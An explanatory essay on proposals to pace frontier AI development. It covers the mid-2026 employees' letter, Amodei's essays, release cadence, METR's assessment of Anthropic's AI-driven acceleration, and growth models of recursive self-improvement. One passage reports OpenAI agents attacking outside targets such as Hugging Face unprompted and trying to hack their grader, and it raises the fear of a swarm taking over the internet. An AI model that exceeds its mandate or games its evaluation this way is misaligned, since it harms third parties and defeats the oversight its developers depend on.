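# Pacing AI development by limiting training runs and the compute given to unreleased models

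## How frontier models are built and what pacing would limit

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability while people keep using existing models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. In 2026 a handful of companies build most of them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies now use their newest models to help build the next ones, which is the main reason pacing came under active discussion that summer. If better models speed up the research that produces better models, capability could grow faster than anyone can test or secure it. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and they call it full once humans no longer take part, a stage no company claims to have reached.

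### From first experiments to release

Most of the public detail on where AI models take part in this work comes from Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*. The report covers only Anthropic, which did the measuring itself, often with Claude as the judge.

Work on a new model starts with small experiments. Researchers test changes to the model's design, data or training method on models far smaller than the one they plan to build, and keep the changes that help. Each experiment uses a small fraction of the compute needed to train the final model, but a company runs a great many of them, on chips that could otherwise train a large model or serve customers.

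AI models have moved furthest into this stage. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Models also run experiments. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as a real-world gain, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

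Choosing which experiment to run is harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked Claude to propose a next step from the same point. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter and which results to trust.

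The best ideas then go into pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. A model is essentially a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and pretraining adjusts them over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The total computation is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At this stage, AI models help mainly with the engineering around the run. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours. The company estimated that this would ordinarily have taken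 two to three days.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. Much of the compute goes into the attempts, because the model has to produce a long stretch of work before there is anything to grade. Some tasks can be checked automatically, and for others developers often use an existing model to grade the work. Pretraining and RL both count as training runs, which are continuous processes that use a set of computers to adjust a model's parameters.

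Testing usually takes much less compute. Staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and behaviour the developer did not intend, and models do some of the grading here too. The stages overlap, so a company may test early versions of one model while it trains the next.

Once a model works, its developer can use it inside the company, a stage that outsiders hardly see. Running the model (inference) uses research compute, just as experiments do. Tim Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. Anthropic's chart of code output marks when Mythos Preview became available internally and, later, when it was released.

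Once a model is released, the developer starts spending compute on external inference, which means running the model for customers. Many of the obvious rules would apply at this point, such as requiring developers to test models before selling them and to report what they ship. But if a successor takes six months to build and the company works with the current model for three of those months before releasing it, half of that model's contribution to its successor happens before a release rule applies. In a comment on the employees' letter described below, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules for public models alone would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems beyond independent scrutiny.

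### Effective compute

The amount of hardware is only part of what makes a model capable. Methods improve as well, so that the same number of operations buys more. The standard way to combine the two is

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency is a ratio to a reference method. A method that needs a third of the compute to predict text as well as the reference has an efficiency of 3. In the example above, the company's run used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that year's method can serve as the reference, with an efficiency of 1. If the company has twice the chips a year later and a method three times as efficient, its new run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its effective compute is 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times that of the old run. If a regulator had frozen the physical size of the run, effective compute would still have tripled.

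That is why AI-assisted research complicates any limit on hardware. Chips and power stations take years to build, whereas better methods come from experiments and code, which models have begun to take over. The identity is a simplification, since some improvements help only in large runs and the ratio depends on the measure used. It also doesn't give the rate at which effective compute turns into useful ability.

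### The employees' letter of July 2026

The word "pacing" took on its present meaning on 28 July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then outrun our ability to understand or control the results. They argue that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

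News reports interpreted this differently. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described a request for help in building the tools to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. Nolan's reading fits the text, since the signatories ask for a way to slow AI down but don't specify when it should be used.

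The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. A copy of the list saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The entries include 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was quoting a total of 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. It also notes that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the aim as companies, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

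The signatories disagree widely about pacing, as their personal comments under the letter show. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the present pace is dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, calls pacing a heavy-handed measure that may never be necessary, and warns against arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture true risk. Danny Sawyer of Google expects any attempt to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

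They also differ on who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI is not sure that automated research is the right thing to pace, or the only thing. So the letter is good evidence that people close to the work want the option, but very weak evidence for any particular limit.

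Some critics thought the statement was too mild. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security breaches, when many signatories mean the loss of human control.

### Amodei's essay of September 2026

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown, for two reasons. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI helps to build its successors. (The next section compares this claim with measurements.) Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without being told to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that a similar but more capable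 swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

He saw little value in a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed a call for one, because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. Models then could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive people effectively, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later models. Current models can do both, and he believes that even another year or two for alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) would greatly reduce the risk.

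Amodei proposes three steps, not strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, for legal reasons.
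- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece, lists four levels for the last step, agreement with China. They run from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, and include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement modelled on the SALT missile treaties. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Others saw self-interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would shield incumbents such as Anthropic from newcomers. That objection bears on who should write the rules and whom they should cover, but not on how fast AI development should go.

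### Pacing, halting and delaying release

By pacing, Amodei means that companies take adequate time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it. He explicitly excludes halting training or technical progress. *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, had gathered over 50,000 signatures for a halt, in the form of a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing as both infeasible and undesirable. The distinction between pacing and halting is less sharp than he makes it, because a full pause is at the top of his own ladder of steps with China.

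A developer can delay a model's release and still use the model to build the next one, so delayed release differs from pacing, though the two are easy to confuse. Musk, who also backed the September essay, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would give the public and defenders against cyberattacks more time, but Fist and Khan worry that it would also leave one company with abilities that nobody else has.

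Fist and Khan find the word "pacing" vague and propose a narrower version. Government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis. It would then give companies incentives to move people and compute from those activities to spreading existing AI through the economy and to research that makes further automation safer. In their view, innovation as a whole need not slow down, even if frontier development does.

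A limit can apply at several stages of development. It can cap the FLOP used in a training run. It can govern how a company divides its compute, for instance by reserving a minimum share for outside customers. It can restrict which models may do research, for instance by imposing a waiting period before a newly trained model may help build its successor. Or it can cap how capable the resulting model may be or how much risk it may pose.

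## How quickly new models followed one another in 2026

How soon any of these limits would matter depends on how quickly new models now follow one another. People often say that development cycles have shrunk from months to weeks. A development cycle is the time from one model being ready for use in research to its successor being ready. Outsiders can see release dates, but they rarely see when a model is ready for use in research.

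### Release dates

The table lists the main OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February 2025 to November 2026 by announcement date. It leaves out small models and some interim ones, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which came out shortly after the stronger Mythos Preview. Where the table gives only a month for a release, it shows the gap between releases as a range.

| OpenAI | Date | Days since last | Anthropic | Date | Days since last |
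| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | – |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
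| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jun 2026 | 39–68 | Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 65–94 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 39 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 59–88 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 21 |
| | | | Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 40–69 |

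OpenAI's average gap between new models fell from 72 days between February and December 2025 to 53 days from then until September 2026. Anthropic's fell from 68 days to 50 over nearly the same periods. Both fell by about a quarter, much less than a drop from "months to weeks" would be, and OpenAI had already released two models about four weeks apart in 2025.

The gaps between releases did not keep shrinking during 2026. OpenAI's shortest gap came in March, and its last two were both longer than eight weeks. The table ends with the new models that the blogger Zvi noted in November in *AI #195*. Fable 5.2 came at least 40 days after Opus 5.5. Anthropic's three-week gap in September is a little misleading because Fable and Opus are separate product lines. Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5. The autumn gaps reflect decisions to pause and to hold back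 models, as well as the speed of development.

Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined the progression from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It felt like an acceleration to him, but he thought it was too early to tell because Mythos was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

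A new release may not be a newly pretrained model. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as a larger pretraining effort and o3 as the product of far more reinforcement learning (RL), so the 48 days between their releases don't show how long either took to build. A developer can also put an existing pretrained model through another round of RL and sell the result under a new version number. This is usually much quicker than pretraining a new model. Customers often can't tell which they are getting, and the version number is weak evidence at best.

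Companies also develop several models at once. A company that takes six months to build a model, and has three in progress at evenly staggered stages, will release one every two months. If extra staff and chips let it add a fourth, the gap falls to about six and a half weeks, though each model still takes six months. The gaps between releases can also be longer than the gaps between new models, since a company may build several generations for its own use and release only one.

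### METR's study of Anthropic

Better evidence about the cycle has to come from inside a company. In autumn 2026, an outside group called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examined Anthropic at length. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Donations fund METR, and it accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and tokens to run their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

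The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, reprinted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute, headcounts, staff surveys, code counts and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

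The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Zvi reports. Put another way, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a passage of the report that Chan and Huamani quote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

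Such a confidence interval covers the scatter in the scores but not doubts about whether the index measures the right thing, and METR's overall judgement is less precise. Most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

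This surprised people who follow the question closely. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had expected diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on compute to make a clear acceleration unlikely without a remarkable increase in something else. Zvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had modelled the effect, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's team arrived at a larger figure than it had expected, which is somewhat reassuring about its judgement.

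The result also depends on models that the public has never used. METR describes three of them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its documentation for a released model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer, unreleased models. Zvi thinks the unreleased models change the shape of the trend as well as its slope. In his view, they rule out the argument that Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at the old rate, which the public models alone would allow.

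The closest thing to a cycle of weeks in the public evidence is three training runs that ended within four months. But the end dates don't show when the runs began, whether each involved new pretraining, or whether Model 2 was ready early enough to help much with Model 4. If the three runs were successive rounds of RL on one pretrained model, they could have ended weeks apart even if a new pretrained model still took many months.

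Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. METR's data also show a speedup, but of about a factor of two and starting earlier, in October 2025. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, so there may have been a further speedup since then.

### The baseline and the benchmarks

A ratio of 1.9 could reflect slow earlier growth as well as fast recent growth. METR concedes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company's normal growth rate was a third higher than the rate measured for those years, the ratio would fall to about 1.4.

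Epoch AI found that the best score from any company on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a heavier emphasis on reinforcement learning. It happened when AI wrote little of the code. Anthropic's later acceleration could be partly due to its catching up with a change that others had made earlier, though I know of no public data that would settle this.

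The choice of tasks could also inflate the figure. Anthropic's index mostly covers work that a program or a language model can grade, whereas much of real research is messier. RL works best on gradable tasks, so scores on them may rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI found a possible sign of this when it checked four measures of capability for acceleration. Three sped up, but a single straight line best fitted the fourth, which uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on this kind of setting. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

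METR also gives reasons why its estimate might be too low. The index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. Whether faster cycles compound in that way is a separate question from their current speed.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Zvi reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR saw no sign in Anthropic's records that it did. Training compute has been growing all along, and steady growth helps to produce a steady trend, but compute would have had to grow faster than before to speed the trend up. The finding weakens Todd's suggestion as an explanation for the whole year, although an unusually large run might still account for some of the jump at Mythos.

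METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, and Infobae reports METR's central estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and without its help Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace.

AI's share was probably smaller at first. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic similarly wrote that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", as quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic said it had interviewed the people involved, who had worked without significant help from the models of the time, but could not substantiate this publicly because the details were sensitive. Even in October 2026, staff told METR that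 AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are less important so far.

There is a rival explanation that METR's finding on training compute doesn't exclude. Anthropic may have expanded its compute for experiments faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas with. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

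software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI. If labour and research compute both double, the rate of progress doubles too, because the exponents add up to 1. If only labour doubles, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Extra labour alone would therefore account for 46% of the gain, and the rest would need the extra compute. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at under 50%, and says his result doesn't depend on this particular equation.

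How much this reduces METR's 80% depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its experiments and on what counts as a cause. If the company bought the extra compute because AI had made more experiments worth running, it seems fair to give AI some of the credit for those experiments too. But the distinction matters in practice for pacing. Tadepalli concludes that his account favours rules that restrict research compute, because such rules would immediately constrain a company whose researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on.

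### Why twelvefold productivity is not twelvefold progress

In informal Slack polls and interviews cited in the study, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain does not equal the company's.

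A good deal of earlier work supports that caution. METR (2026) surveyed AI users in the spring and noted that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and criticised the company's use of a staff survey, for reasons including its sample size, framing and coarse questions. When Anthropic published a survey that suggested a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people spent on it. It suggested that Anthropic could reasonably leave such surveys out if the company didn't find them informative.

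Even if people answer accurately, they tend to think of the tasks where AI helps most. If a researcher spends half the week on tasks that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on meetings, judgement and waiting for results, a week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of a week, which is about 1.85 times as fast overall.

Even if all research labour really did increase twelvefold, progress would speed up by much less. With research compute held fixed, Greenblatt's formula gives 12^0.55, or about 3.9 times the old rate of software progress. Effective compute grows through both better software and larger training runs. If the two used to contribute equally and only software speeds up, overall growth is about 2.5 times the old rate. This rough calculation shows that the staff's claims about themselves and METR's claims about the company could both be right.

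Counting code raises the same difficulty. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that an eightfold increase means a gain of more than twofold per researcher from coding agents alone. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about quality and concision, since a model can easily write three lines where a person would have written one.

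### What Anthropic withheld

Readers have limited evidence with which to check METR's conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely state its highest-level conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the removed evidence.

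Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who favours pacing. It is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

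Zvi thinks METR is implying that the case is stronger with the redacted evidence than without it. That may be true, but METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

An episode from August shows why an outside reader was still useful. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with METR's findings from the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the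 private report's leading indicators. The public statement was literally consistent with this, but a reader would be unlikely to guess how close to two the estimate was.

METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

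### The companies' own measures

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Zvi cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Six months of data is not much to extrapolate from, particularly when the models doing the rating also change.

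OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also from September, that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

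These figures are hard to compare with METR's. OpenAI's measure which tasks a system can finish and how often people have to step in, and Anthropic's 26% measures who leads the work. METR's 1.9 is a rate of improvement in the resulting models. A company with an automated intern could still move only slightly faster if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. A company could also double its pace with AI that never leads the work, which is closer to what Anthropic's staff described to METR.

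## Whether faster cycles feed on themselves

METR attributes most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. The speedup could be a one-time gain from a new tool, or it could be an early stage of a feedback loop in which each gain in speed leads to the next. A feedback loop would make the case for pacing much stronger.

### How the loop works

The loop starts when a company trains a model that is better at research than the last one. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and find improvements faster. The next model then arrives sooner, or on the same date with more improvements. If it is also better at research than the model that helped build it, research speeds up again.

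Research keeps accelerating only if each new model raises the pace again. If one model doubles the pace and its successors add nothing further, research continues at twice the old pace. Raising the pace gets harder over time because researchers find the easy improvements first.

Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, gave a simple hypothetical example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. An AI system that can do all of a researcher's work writes three research papers in three months. The findings make the system twice as efficient to run, so the same chips can now run two copies. If the next doubling in efficiency takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, and progress accelerates even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows. If it takes six, twice the original number, the pace stays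 the same.

### The growth model and its threshold

Most economic work on the question starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it reads

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

- A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute buys.
- R is research effort, which combines the work of people and AI systems with the compute they use for experiments.
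- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. It is usually lower, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same effort produces growth that is slower by a factor of 2^β.

If R stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. AI can change this because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers the extreme case in which AI does all the research and the number of chips is constant. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β (λ/β > 1).

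The ratio λ/β is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In Davidson's example, λ is 1 because two copies write twice as many papers as one. The ratio is about 2.4 if the second doubling of efficiency takes four papers and about 0.7 if it takes eight.

Today R rises less than in proportion to A, because people still do much of the work and better algorithms don't make more chips. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by only φ%. The condition for acceleration is then

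φ × λ/β > 1.

The left-hand side is the strength of the loop. If φ is 0.5, for instance, λ/β has to exceed 2.

In this equation, efficiency becomes infinite by some finite date whenever the strength is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally, since some limit would stop the growth first. He also shows that the result depends on treating improvement as continuous, when in practice it comes in cycles that take time.

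### Cycles that keep getting shorter

An example with made-up numbers shows why the length of a cycle matters so much. Suppose the first development cycle takes 6 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The tenth cycle takes about a week and the twentieth about five hours. However many cycles there are, they all fit within

6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months.

In theory, infinitely many models would appear before the end of month 20. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar series in 1985. If the first doubling of computing speed took two years, and computers twice as fast could do the work for the next doubling in half the time, all the doublings together would take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

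If two of the first six months go to a training run that nobody can shorten, only the other four shrink, again by a factor of 0.7 per cycle. The table gives both versions in months.

| Cycle | Length, no minimum | Time elapsed | Length with a fixed 2-month run | Time elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 13.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
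| 4 | 2.1 | 15.2 | 3.4 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 16.6 | 3.0 | 21.1 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 2.2 | 33.0 |

With the fixed run, the company has finished only four cycles by month 20. Its cycles approach two months but never get that short, so it never builds more than six models a year.

Ord proves that if cycles have any minimum length, only a finite number fit into a given time, so capability can't become infinite however much each cycle adds. He thinks such a minimum is likely. Some loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around itself, take only seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes a model better and would probably soon stop producing gains.

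Growth can still be very fast. If each cycle in the example doubled effective compute, the company's effective compute would grow fourfold a year at first and nearly 64-fold a year by the end. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress into each year.

Shrinking cycles are also weak evidence of a coming runaway. If each cycle lasts 6 months divided by its number, the first six last 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1 months, all at least as short as the first six in the table without a minimum. Yet as this pattern continues, the total time grows without limit and the runaway never comes. An observer who saw only the first six cycles would probably predict a runaway and be wrong. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He suggests that frontier companies report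 how long their cycles take, especially for pretraining and RL.

### How strong the loop is now

Researchers can estimate λ/β from history by comparing how fast efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. In his 2023 talk, Davidson cited Epoch AI's analysis of programs that recognise images in the ImageNet dataset. The second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first, which puts λ/β just above 1. He called the data very noisy and noted that the algorithms behind general AI might behave differently. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth applied the same kind of comparison to AI software more widely and found that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated the research.

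Those estimates are about a future in which AI does all the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop as it is now. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their calculation uses three quantities:

- Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so they set λ/β at 1.
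- Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The third quantity, how much each extra point raises research effort, is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

If each point increased research effort by about 15%, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is the condition for the loop to sustain itself.

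For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's staff survey, which reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when AI gave engineers almost no benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR's spring survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and at those rates the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

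But the paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold. With research effort still tripling, λ/β would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% from the staff survey. So the conclusion that the loop falls short depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

The loop is probably also getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The staff polls in METR's study suggest a steep recent rise, since the reported gain doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's most capable internal model. If the newer model scored five points higher, that would be about 15% per point, and if it scored ten points higher, about 7%. The polls are weak evidence, but an average over 16 points could easily hide a recent change.

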